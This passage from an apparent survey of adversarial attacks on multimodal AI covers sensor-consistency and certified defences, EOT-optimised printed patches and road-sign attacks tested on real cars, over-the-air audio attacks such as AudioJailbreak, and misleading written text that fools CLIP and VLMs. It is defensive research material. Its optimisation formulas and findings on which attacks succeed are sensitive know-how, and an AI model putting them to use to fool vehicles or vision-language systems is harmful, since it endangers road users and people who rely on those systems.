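| Kitchen actions, video frames | 30.2 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Kitchen actions, sound | 30.2 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars, camera image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars, laser depth | 93.5 | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Positive or negative film review, text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

On clean data, the defence lowered the score for cars by about 3 points and slightly improved the other two tasks. It identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time on the driving data, but on the kitchen clips it recognised clean inputs as clean only 67% of the time, so it would often raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues explain that the driving inputs largely repeat one another, whereas a kitchen's sounds and images carry different information and can differ without any attack.

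The high driving scores depend on the attacker changing one input digitally without affecting the others. The three inputs were a camera image, a depth map from the laser and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. A physical object in front of the car could corrupt both the image and the camera-based depth map, and the laser would then disagree with the other two. The kitchen model has a similar problem, since motion data normally come from the video frames. The attacks also used only 10 PGD steps, and a longer search might do more damage, as it did against LLaVA.

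When a system has only two sensors, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong. If the camera shows an empty road and the laser detects an obstacle, an attacker may have hidden a real obstacle from the camera or sent false echoes to the laser. The system could favor the laser by default, because false echoes require special equipment while a patch requires only a printer, but then anyone with that equipment could control the outcome. Braking at every disagreement protects against obstacles hidden from one sensor, but it lets an attacker stop the car by fooling either one. If an object evades both sensors, as Cao's cone did, comparing them doesn't reveal the attack.

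Zhou and colleagues recommend that future systems estimate each sensor's reliability, check the sensors against each other and fall back safely when one degrades badly. Khan and colleagues report that the driving research they reviewed lacks defences that take account of consistency between sensors. They also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false laser echoes, intended to make both sensors detect the same phantom obstacle.

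### A guarantee from random samples

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a certified defence that doesn't need to find the false input. Like randomised smoothing, it takes a vote over many random versions of an input, but it discards most of the data instead of adding noise. It draws a few elements, such as pixels or video frames, at random from each modality, classifies the sample, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer. If the attacker has altered only a few elements, many of the samples will contain none of them, and the model will classify those samples as it would have without the attack.

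Suppose there are two modalities of 1,000 elements each, the system samples 10 from each, and the attacker alters 50 elements of one modality. The probability that a sample avoids all the altered elements is

$$\rho = \binom{950}{10} \Big/ \binom{1000}{10} \approx 0.597$$

If the attacker alters 50 elements in both modalities, the sample has to avoid them twice, and the probability falls to $0.597^2 \approx 0.357$.

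Let $p$ be the correct class's share of the votes before the attack, and suppose there are only two classes. The attacker can influence only the samples that contain altered elements, which are a share $1-\rho$ of the total. In the worst case all of these had voted for the correct class and now vote against it. The correct class still gets at least half of the votes if

$$p - (1-\rho) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \ge 1.5 - \rho$$

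If an attacker targets one modality, the correct class needs about 90.3% of the votes before the attack. If the attacker targets both, it would need 114.3%, which is more than all of the votes, so no guarantee is possible.

The theorem in the paper gives the same result. For altered elements, and apart from tiny rounding terms, it requires

$$p_A - (1-\rho) \ge p_B + (1-\rho)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the leading class and the runner-up. With two classes $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which leads back to $p_A \ge 1.5 - \rho$.

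Sampling 5 elements from each modality instead of 10 would restore the guarantee. With both modalities attacked, $\rho$ would then be about 0.598 and the required share about 90.2%, but the model would have to recognise its input from half as much data. Only samples from attacked modalities lower $\rho$, so a clean second modality helps here because the system can sample heavily from it without weakening the guarantee. Wang and colleagues therefore advise sampling less from the modality that the attacker can alter more, which requires the defender to know in advance which modality that is.

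In their experiments, Wang and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 100 samples with 99.9% confidence. In the example with one modality attacked, even two dissenting votes out of 100 would be too many to establish a share of 90.3%.

In a test on recognising emotions from clips with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio values, MMCert sampled 5 frames and 1,000 audio values at a time. When the attacker could alter 8 frames and 8 audio values, MMCert guaranteed the correct answer for more than 40% of the clips. An earlier method that samples from a single pool of frames and audio values guaranteed none. With 10 of each altered, MMCert guaranteed none either. Its theorem then requires the leading class to be about 93 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, and even a unanimous vote of 100 samples can't establish that lead at 99.9% confidence, so more samples would help.

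MMCert's guarantee depends on how many elements an attacker alters, so it doesn't cover faint noise across a whole recording, which alters nearly all of the 79,380 audio values, or a small sticker that stays in view throughout a clip, which alters every video frame. In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues identified the road in images of 465,750 pixels, sampling 9,000 pixels from the camera image and 1,000 from a depth image. With those settings, the theorem can't give a guarantee once the attacker has altered more than 35 pixels of the camera image, far fewer than a legible word on a nearby sign would cover.

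## Making a pattern or a sound work in the physical world

The printer, the light, the camera and the software that prepares the picture all alter a printed pattern before it reaches the encoder, and different steps remove different parts of it.

### From the file to the camera

Distance determines how much detail the camera can record. If a camera's focal length is $f$, measured in pixels, an object of width $S$ at distance $d$ covers

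$$s = \frac{f\,S}{d}$$

pixels in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 10 cm wide covers 100 pixels at 1 metre and 20 at 5 metres, so its area shrinks from 10,000 pixels to 400. Suppose the pattern consists of 100 by 100 cells, each a millimetre wide. At 5 metres every pixel blends about 25 of them. If the attacker raised and lowered neighbouring cells by 4 in turn, the changes average out to almost nothing. If they raised every cell in a blob 2 cm wide by 4, the blob still covers four pixels from side to side and keeps most of its change.

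Turning the patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. If it moves 1 cm sideways while the shutter is open, it smears over 10 pixels at 1 metre and 2 pixels at 5 metres. Resizing can degrade the patch even more. When software shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to the 224 that many encoders take, a patch 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 2.3.

| Step | Effect on the pattern | What it mostly removes |
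|---|---|---|
| Printing | Replaces colours the printer can't make and shifts others | Faint colour differences |
| Lighting | Brightens, darkens or tints the whole pattern | Little, unless glare or shadow hides part of it |
| Distance and angle | Leave fewer pixels for the pattern | Fine detail |
| Poor focus and motion | Blend neighbouring points | Fine detail |
| Camera sensor | Adds random noise | Changes fainter than the noise |
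| Image processing and compression | Smooth the picture and discard detail | Fine detail, especially in colour |
| Resizing | Blends blocks of pixels | Fine detail that survived the other steps |

In an early experiment on the combined loss, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*) printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed them with a phone held roughly straight on, and cropped each picture out of the photograph. They used a crude attack that takes one large gradient step and a finer one that takes many small steps towards an unlikely label. With changes of up to 16/255, the classifier was right on 36% of pictures under the crude attack, both in the original files and in the photographs. Under the finer attack, it was right on only 1% of the files but 60% of the photographs.

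Printing and photographing the pictures undid 72% of the finer attack's successes and 12.5% of the crude one's. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only pictures that had fooled the classifier with high confidence, the finer attack lost 87.5% of its successes. They suggest that it had reached that confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that the photograph destroyed.

They also simulated some of the steps separately. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the successes for two of their three attacks and less than 20% for the third. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the successes for attacks that take many steps. This fits the table, in that attacks mostly survive changes that affect the whole picture evenly but not those that disturb fine detail.

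### Optimising for the average view

An attacker can prepare for these losses by including them in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range $T$ of possible views, which may differ in size, rotation, brightness, noise and so on. Each view $t$ turns the altered object $x'$ into the picture $t(x')$ that the classifier would receive. The search then solves

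$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over views. The first term rewards a high probability of the target label, and the second penalises a visible difference $d$ from the original object $x$, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty. Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attacker draws a random batch of views at each step and follows their average gradient.

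Suppose one change to the pattern raises the target's score by 3 in one view and lowers it by 3 in another, while a second change raises it by 1 in both. Optimising for the first view alone would select the first change, but EOT selects the second because its average gain is 1, compared with zero for the first. EOT therefore tends to remove detail that works only at an exact position or scale.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 200 combinations of a simulated 3D object and a randomly chosen target label. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 83.4% of simulated views. They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and got it right in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and got it right in 10. The printer's colours were visibly wrong, but the search had included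 random colour errors and the attack still worked.

These results cover a narrow range of distances. In the simulations, the farthest camera position was only a fifth farther away than the nearest. By comparison, when a car approaches a sign from 50 metres to 5 metres, the sign becomes ten times as wide in the car's camera image. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object.

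This is why the method favours large, visible patterns. In the linear stop-sign model from earlier, faint noise of 4/255 on every value lowered the score by 2.4, enough to turn 1.2 into −1.2. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels holds only 7,500 values, but an attacker who starts from mid-grey can move each one by half the full range, which lowers the score by

$$7{,}500 \times 0.5 \times 0.001 = 3.75$$

Now suppose that printing and photographing remove two thirds of each change. The noise then lowers the score by 0.8, so the answer is still "stop sign", and the attacker can't make the noise stronger without exceeding the limit. The patch still lowers the score by 1.25, just enough to change the answer, and the attacker can enlarge it or use coarser shapes, which lose less when printed and photographed. Keeping the pattern in one place is also more practical, because someone who sticks paper on a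 sign can't change the sky behind it.

Faint noise can still work after printing, however. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) used a real printer and phone camera to compute the attack. At each step they printed the altered pictures, photographed them and computed the loss from the photograph. They then updated the file as if the printer and camera had changed nothing, a method that also defeats rounding as a defence. The classifier recognised five of their six pictures without an attack. Ordinary PGD at 4/255 fooled it on all six files, but it recognised three of them once they were printed. When the attack was computed using the printer and camera, the classifier recognised none of the printed pictures.

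The experiment by Xu and colleagues refutes the idea that a printer and a camera reliably remove faint noise. It gives only thin support to their conclusion that practitioners should assume physical attacks can be as effective as digital ones, because it used six pictures and still showed a large gap between the two. They also had the classifier's weights, aimed for any wrong label, and cropped every picture to fill the frame. They took one photograph of each printout, so it is unclear how often the final noise would work in a second photograph or from across a street.

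### Early patches and road signs

The adversarial patch dates from 2017. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, averaged over random photographs and random positions as well as over rotations and sizes:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\big]$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into photograph $x$ at place $l$ after transformation $t$. Because the search averages over scenes, the attacker doesn't need to know where anyone will put the patch. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but switched to "toaster" with 99% confidence when a printed patch was placed beside the banana.

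Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier has to name one object even when the picture shows several. The classifier learns to pick the most salient object, and the search produces something more salient than any real toaster. In digital tests the patch did far better than a picture of a toaster at the same size. They expected an object detector to report a toaster where the patch was and still detect the rest of the scene correctly. That did not hold for some later models, since the road patch disrupted two camera-laser detectors. The printed toaster patch had only a weak effect on a phone app whose model they had not used in the search, and only when it filled a large part of the picture.

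Road signs add the problem of a moving camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, doubted that simulated views capture everything that happens outdoors, so they also used real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels. They confined the change to a few areas of the sign, shaped to look like graffiti. To keep the colours printable, they added a penalty,

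$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

where $R$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ the set of colours the printer can make. The product for a colour is zero if that colour matches any printable one, so only unprintable colours add to the penalty.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label in all the stationary test images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The team had trained this classifier itself, knew its weights, and gave it pictures already cropped to the sign. A car's software first has to find the sign in the whole scene, and it processes many frames before the car needs to act.

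Attackers can also avoid printing losses by keeping the pattern unchanged. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used ordinary stickers and searched only for the best position and angle at which to paste them, which colour errors hardly affect. They developed the attack on face recognition and extended it to traffic signs.

Attacks on infrared cameras need a different material, because a thermal camera records the heat a surface gives off and differences between printed colours largely disappear from its picture. In 2023 Wei's group attacked thermal detectors with pieces of insulating material, and searched for shapes and positions instead of colours.

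### From loudspeaker to microphone

A sound passes through a similar chain. If $x$ is the original recording and $\delta$ the attacker's change, the microphone receives approximately

$$y = h * (x + \delta) + n$$

where $n$ is background noise and $h$ describes what the loudspeaker, room and microphone do to a single click. The star stands for convolution, which replaces every sample with a copy of $h$ at that sample's strength and adds the copies together.

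The loudspeaker removes pitches it can't reproduce. Small loudspeakers lose most of the bass, and cheap ones add distortion. The room then adds echoes, which overlap with the changes the attacker has precisely timed. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at 16,000 samples a second. An echo that travels only 17 cm further partly cancels a tone of 1,000 hertz, so moving the microphone by a hand's width changes which pitches the echoes weaken. At the microphone, background noise covers the faintest changes. If speech arrives at 60 decibels, a change 36 decibels below it arrives at 24, which is quieter than the background noise in most living rooms. Noise suppression and compression in the device may remove still more.

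EOT works here too, with simulated or recorded rooms in place of camera views. The search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h,\,n}\big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid h * (x + \delta) + n\big)\big]$$

and has the same side effect, since a change that works in many rooms usually has to be louder. Carlini and Wagner's precise attack on speech recognition in 2018 did not survive playback through a loudspeaker. Qin and colleagues made theirs robust to simulated rooms, which is a weaker test than a real one. Yakura and Sakuma did play their recordings aloud and made a recogniser transcribe short phrases. In 2025 Guangke Chen and colleagues applied the idea to audio language models in *AudioJailbreak*, where they simulated reverberation during the search and reported that the altered sound still worked over the air.

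A loudspeaker attack has an advantage over a printed patch because the attacker can repeat the sound until one attempt succeeds. If the assistant acts on the first command it recognises, a single success is enough, even if it ignored every earlier attempt.

### Tests on complete systems

The physical experiments differ a great deal in how much of a real system they include.

| Experiment | What was real | What was missing |
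|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues' simulated objects | The classifier | Printer, light and camera |
| Kurakin and colleagues' and Xu and colleagues' prints | Printer and camera | Changes in distance, a real scene |
| Athalye and colleagues' printed objects | Printer, camera and many viewpoints | Long distances, a system that acts |
| Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign | Sign, moving car and camera | Commercial software, a car that reacts |

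*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* closes most of these gaps. The researchers drove four recent car models past printed hiding attacks, which are meant to stop a system from detecting a sign. They tested three published methods on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and built each attack on two public detectors. They had to recreate the methods because none of the original teams had released code. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly measured transfer between academic models.

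Both successes were on the same car's stop-sign function. One used a method whose published transfer rate was below 20%, while the method with the highest published rate, almost 90%, failed on every car. Published transfer rates therefore poorly predicted which attack would work on which product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* had reported consistent success on the road in 2019, but it used different signs and a different system, so the two results don't contradict each other.

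The researchers suspect that the cars' memory for detected signs explains much of why the attacks failed. To check for this memory, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory.

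The team also measured how often printed attacks hid a stop sign from detectors whose weights the attacker knew. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each attack worked at each distance. RP2 is the method from Eykholt's group, adapted to detectors, and SIB and FTE are the other two.

| Distance in metres | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
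| 10–15 | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Estimated success against a car with memory | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

RP2 worked best from far away, even though the patch covers fewer pixels in the camera image at that distance. The sign shrinks in the same proportion, according to the optics formula, so the detector also has fewer pixels from which to recognise it.

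The last row multiplies the success rates along the car's approach, because a hiding attack fails as soon as the car stores the sign. If an attack works half of the time at each of five moments, it hides the sign throughout in only $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of approaches. Making a false sign appear takes only one success, so the same rates give $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. For SIB, which has both versions, the estimates were 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for faking one. Against detectors the attacks had not been built for, the figures were 12.4% and 64.2%. The commercial tests covered only hiding attacks, so they provide little evidence about faking a sign, which these estimates suggest is more likely to succeed.

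The multiplication treats moments as independent, but a print that fools a camera at 20 metres will usually fool it at 19 metres too, so hiding is probably easier than the formula suggests. The result also depends on how long a car needs to store a sign. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs one second and about 2% if it needs half a second. The team averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to one second because it didn't know the true value. The commercial tests took place at 5 mph on a sunny car-park roof, which gave the cars plenty of time to see each sign.

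An attack tested on a moving vehicle can still be digital. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, developed ADvLM, which optimises one noise pattern over several frames and several wordings of the driver's instruction. They instructed a VLM to steer a small autonomous vehicle straight ahead. The vehicle left its route in 7 of 10 runs with the attack and in none without it. However, they added the noise directly to the model's input, so it did not have to survive printing or being photographed. They attribute the errors to the camera missing important features of the road, but the camera worked normally and the noise was added afterwards. An attacker would need access to the data stream inside the vehicle.

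The noise limit was also loose, at 0.1 of the value range, more than six times the 4/255 that many studies use. In a driving simulator, the attack raised the score for collisions with other vehicles from 0.83 to 2.95. Changing the model or the instruction weakened the attack. On a 100-point scale of driving answers, it lowered the DriveLM model's score by 17 points when the researchers had the model's weights and by 7.5 when they had built the noise on another model. When they expanded each test to five wordings of the same instruction, the drop was only 6.6 points, even with the weights.

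Robot arms may be easier targets for printed patches than cars are. The models that control them often view a table from a fixed camera, so a patch has to work at far fewer distances. With the same focal length as before, a 10 cm patch half a metre from the camera covers 200 pixels. In late 2024, Taowen Wang and colleagues put a small colourful patch in view of such models and reported that success on some simulated tasks fell by up to 100%. Simulated tasks leave out the losses from printing and lighting, which should be smaller at a short, stable distance.

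### Defences against patches

A common defence is to detect the patch and blank it out. Developers train a network to mark areas with the strange, high-contrast textures that optimisation tends to produce, then fill those areas with a plain colour before the main model processes the picture. This can work well on patches that resemble the training examples. But a false alarm may erase a real sign, and an attacker might cause one on purpose.

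Patches also don't have to look strange. Brown and colleagues made theirs resemble a tie-dye pattern, and it kept much of its effect. Wei and colleagues used ordinary stickers. In a driving simulator, Xu and colleagues limited a patch to changes of at most 8/255 from a normal texture, and it still cut a detector's average precision from 43.3% to 4.2%. A defence that searches for odd textures would have little to detect, although nobody has shown that this patch works on a real street.

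PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) works without needing to recognise the patch. It covers the picture with one mask at a time, at positions chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a square patch up to 32 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 picture, a grid of 36 positions with masks 64 pixels wide is enough. The classifier labels all 36 masked pictures. If they all get the same label, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system takes each picture with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all 36 results match that picture's label, the system returns that label. If no picture passes this test, the system returns the majority label.

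The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch to a stop sign. One of the first masks hides the patch completely, so the classifier labels that masked picture "stop sign", and still does under any second mask. If all the first-round labels agree, they must therefore be "stop sign". If a masked picture gets the dissenting label "speed limit", one of the second masks will hide the patch and bring back "stop sign", so the dissenting label fails the test. If "stop sign" is itself the dissenting label, the picture with the hidden patch passes the test. The system therefore returns "stop sign" whatever pattern the attacker printed.

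On ImageNet, the best version classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and had a certificate for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, which is about 32 pixels wide. The guarantee depends heavily on patch size. If the model receives the camera's pixels without shrinking them, a 10 cm patch is 25 pixels wide at 4 metres and 33 at 3 metres, so the guarantee stops applying as the car approaches. A larger print exceeds the limit from farther away, and two separate patches also fall outside the guarantee. Larger masks would cover larger patches but hide more of the scene. A stop sign 75 cm wide is about 62 pixels wide at 12 metres, so a single 64-pixel mask can cover it and prevent the classifier from recognising it.

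Cars and robots see a scene many times, so they can compare frames or cameras before they act, but the protection this gives depends on how they combine the results. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time at each of five independent moments. If one detection is enough to store a sign, hiding a real sign succeeds 0.03% of the time, but faking one succeeds 67% of the time. If the system requires three detections out of five, either attack succeeds about 6% of the time. The stricter rule protects slightly less against hiding and much more against faking. However, it makes strong attacks more effective, raising a success rate of 80% per moment to 94% over five.

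Two cameras side by side see nearly the same patch, so the model will often make the same mistake on both images. Cameras farther apart protect better because they see the patch at different angles and sizes. An attacker can weaken this protection with expectation over transformation (EOT) by including all the expected views in the search for a pattern. The resulting pattern is larger or more conspicuous, which makes it easier for a person or a patch detector to spot.

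## Misleading labels, false captions and contradictions between modalities

An attacker can write a false label with just a pen, whereas a printed patch takes a model, a simulation and many rounds of optimisation to make. The camera records the written word with the rest of the scene, and the model treats it as evidence about what the picture shows. False text can also accompany the picture as a caption, a web page or a retrieved document. In all these cases the text is a false claim, unlike a written command, which is meant to change the model's task.

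### Why a word can outweigh an apple

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case. The researchers stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They had already found that single units in CLIP's image encoder respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One unit, for example, responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider".

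CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of candidate captions, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". In a simplified model, the fruit contributes a part of length $a$ to the picture's vector, pointing towards the apple caption. The writing contributes a part of length $b$, pointing towards the iPod caption at right angles to the first. The two cosine similarities are then

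$$s_{\text{apple}} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}, \qquad s_{\text{iPod}} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

Without the note, $b$ is zero, and the similarity is 1 for "apple" and 0 for "iPod". If $b$ equals $a$, both are 0.71. The note therefore raises the similarity for "iPod" and lowers it for "apple", although the apple itself looks the same. Once $b$ is larger than $a$, CLIP labels the image "iPod".

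A small lead is enough for a confident answer, because CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before it turns them into probabilities. With two captions, the odds are

$$e^{100\,(s_{\text{iPod}} - s_{\text{apple}})}$$

so a lead of 0.02 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. The encoder may have registered the apple almost as strongly as the word.

CLIP's training probably explains why the printed word has such a strong influence. Web pictures of book covers, shop fronts and packaging often contain words that also appear in their captions, so recognising printed words helps CLIP match pictures to captions. A printed word narrows down the possible captions much more than a green apple does, since the apple could appear in a recipe, a still life or an advert for a dentist.

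Goh and colleagues also overlaid words on ImageNet photographs automatically, eight times per picture. Writing "pizza" over a chihuahua cut the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised "pizza" to 83.7%. The next most likely labels included pretzel, broccoli and hot dog. None of those words was in the picture, so the attack evidently worked through the meaning of "pizza" and not just its spelling. Symbols can have the same effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

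In the simplified model, removing the word's direction from the vector would restore the apple's similarity to 1, but it would also stop CLIP from recognising real iPods, because the word "iPod" and a photograph of an iPod both point towards the same caption. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, studied this entanglement and looked for parts of the vector space that represent spelling separately from visual content.

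### Sticky notes on a thousand objects

Materzyńska and colleagues' collection of real photographs covers only 20 objects and 8 misleading words. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is much more varied, with 1,162 photographs, 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. Nine people, each with a different phone, photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The team then made two more versions of each photograph. For the clean version, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. For the synthetic version, they put the same word back in a computer font and a matching ink colour. Because the scene stays the same, any difference in accuracy between versions comes from the writing.

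They tested 99 models that match images with captions, as CLIP does, and a dozen VLMs that answer in text. Handwritten notes lowered the accuracy of the 99 models by 26 percentage points on average, and the synthetic words lowered it by 36. Some later papers give the first figure as 26%, which is nearly the same here because accuracy on the clean pictures was close to 100%. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

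| Model | Clean | Handwritten word | Synthetic word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, the version used in LLaVA | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14 | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| ViT-L-14 trained on CommonPool data | 99.5 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
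| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Each model had to choose between two answers, the object and the word on the note. LLaVA's encoder chose the object 33.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and chose the word about twice as often. This format makes the attack easier, because the false answer is one of the two options. A model that describes a picture in its own words might mention both the clock and the note that says "taxi".

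Training data strongly affects accuracy with handwritten notes. The second and third models in the table have the same architecture, but the one trained on CommonPool, a public collection of web data, scored almost 35 points higher. When Westerhoff and colleagues fixed the architecture and training method and varied only the data, accuracy ranged from 68% to 92%. One of the weaker models was trained on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had selected as good matches. CLIP may well have favoured pictures with the caption written in them, which would pass its own weakness on to the new model. Some of the resistant models may be worse at reading text, which would protect them from this attack but make them less useful for other tasks.

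The number of parameters didn't predict how well the 99 models resisted the attack. Encoders that cut the picture into smaller tiles tended to do worse, perhaps because small tiles capture letters better. Larger notes also made the attack more effective.

Among the VLMs, a larger language model seems to help. All the LLaVA models use the same encoder, yet the notes affected the largest far less than the other two. The language model can make a difference because LLaVA passes it a vector for each tile of the picture instead of compressing the whole picture into one. It can receive evidence of both the clock and the word, and a better language model can identify the note as only a note. Size alone isn't enough, since Llama 3.2 Vision is more than twice the size of the largest LLaVA and did worse. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had been less affected by the notes did not clearly help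 and lowered overall performance.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic words are a reliable substitute for handwritten ones. Their figures support this for averages, but much less for individual pictures. With VLMs, handwritten words succeeded on an average of 325 pictures and synthetic words on 297, with only 201 pictures in common. With the caption-matching models, synthetic words succeeded on about 495 pictures and handwritten words on 359, so a digital-only test would overstate the danger.

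Sticky notes with arbitrary words are also a weak form of the attack. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four newer VLMs on SCAM and on a collection by Qraitem and colleagues, who had a VLM write misleading text to suit each picture. GPT-4.1-mini answered correctly 99.1% of the time with SCAM's handwritten notes but only 54.8% with the tailored attacks. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 89.7% to 17.1%, and InternVL3.5 from 78.7% to 4.5%. The two collections use different questions, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a high score on SCAM does not guarantee that a model will resist carefully chosen text.

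### Two texts in the same place

People can usually read a misleading label and discount it. But in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested pictures in which people and models read different things. Their font draws two letters in the same spot, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading, so a single line of type spells two phrases. In one example, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

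The researchers made 300 such pictures and asked ten people and six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, to transcribe them. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read 99.7% of the outlined phrases and 96.3% of the shaded ones. The models read between 80.3% and 99.7% of the outlined phrases, but none read more than 1% of the shaded ones, even when the prompt explained where the shaded phrase was and how to look for it. With this help, several models often returned a second phrase, but it was usually unrelated to the real one.

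Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels reversed the result. The thin outlines became unreadable, and the models got between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded phrases right. The models can therefore read soft shading, but apparently not when sharp lines compete with it. The experiment covers only one font and two resolutions, and it measures transcription, not whether the hidden phrase would change the answer to another question. It does show that a moderator and a model could read different claims in the same product photo. Reading each picture at two sizes would be an easy way to look for a second phrase in this font, but shrinking also erases ordinary small print, so a difference alone wouldn't prove that anyone had hidden anything.

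### False text beside the picture

Text supplied separately from the picture bypasses the image encoder. The language model receives it directly, together with the vectors from the picture, and its output can follow either when they conflict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested which one ten VLMs follow. For 3,000 questions about photographs, documents and mathematical figures, they had GPT-4o write one description supporting the right answer and a similar one supporting a wrong answer. They also paired each picture with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

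Their main measure uses only the cases in which the model gives different answers from the picture alone and from the text alone. When it then receives both, let $p_{\text{txt}}$ be the share of cases in which it repeats the text's answer and $p_{\text{img}}$ the share in which it repeats the picture's. The text preference ratio is

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

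A model should follow the text when the text is correct and the model has misread the picture. A high ratio is therefore not a fault in itself, but it is worrying if it stays the same when the text is false. On photographs, for example, the smallest LLaVA-NeXT model followed correct descriptions in 86.3% of conflicts and false ones in 85.5%.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the test behind the last two columns, the model identifies a web page's brand from a screenshot, and the false text is page code containing another brand's name. Phishing sites can plant such names to avoid detection.

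| Model | Photographs, no text | Photographs, false text | Web pages, no text | Web pages, false code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 78.6 | 55.3 |
| Molmo-7B | 76.3 | 49.3 | 87.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 |

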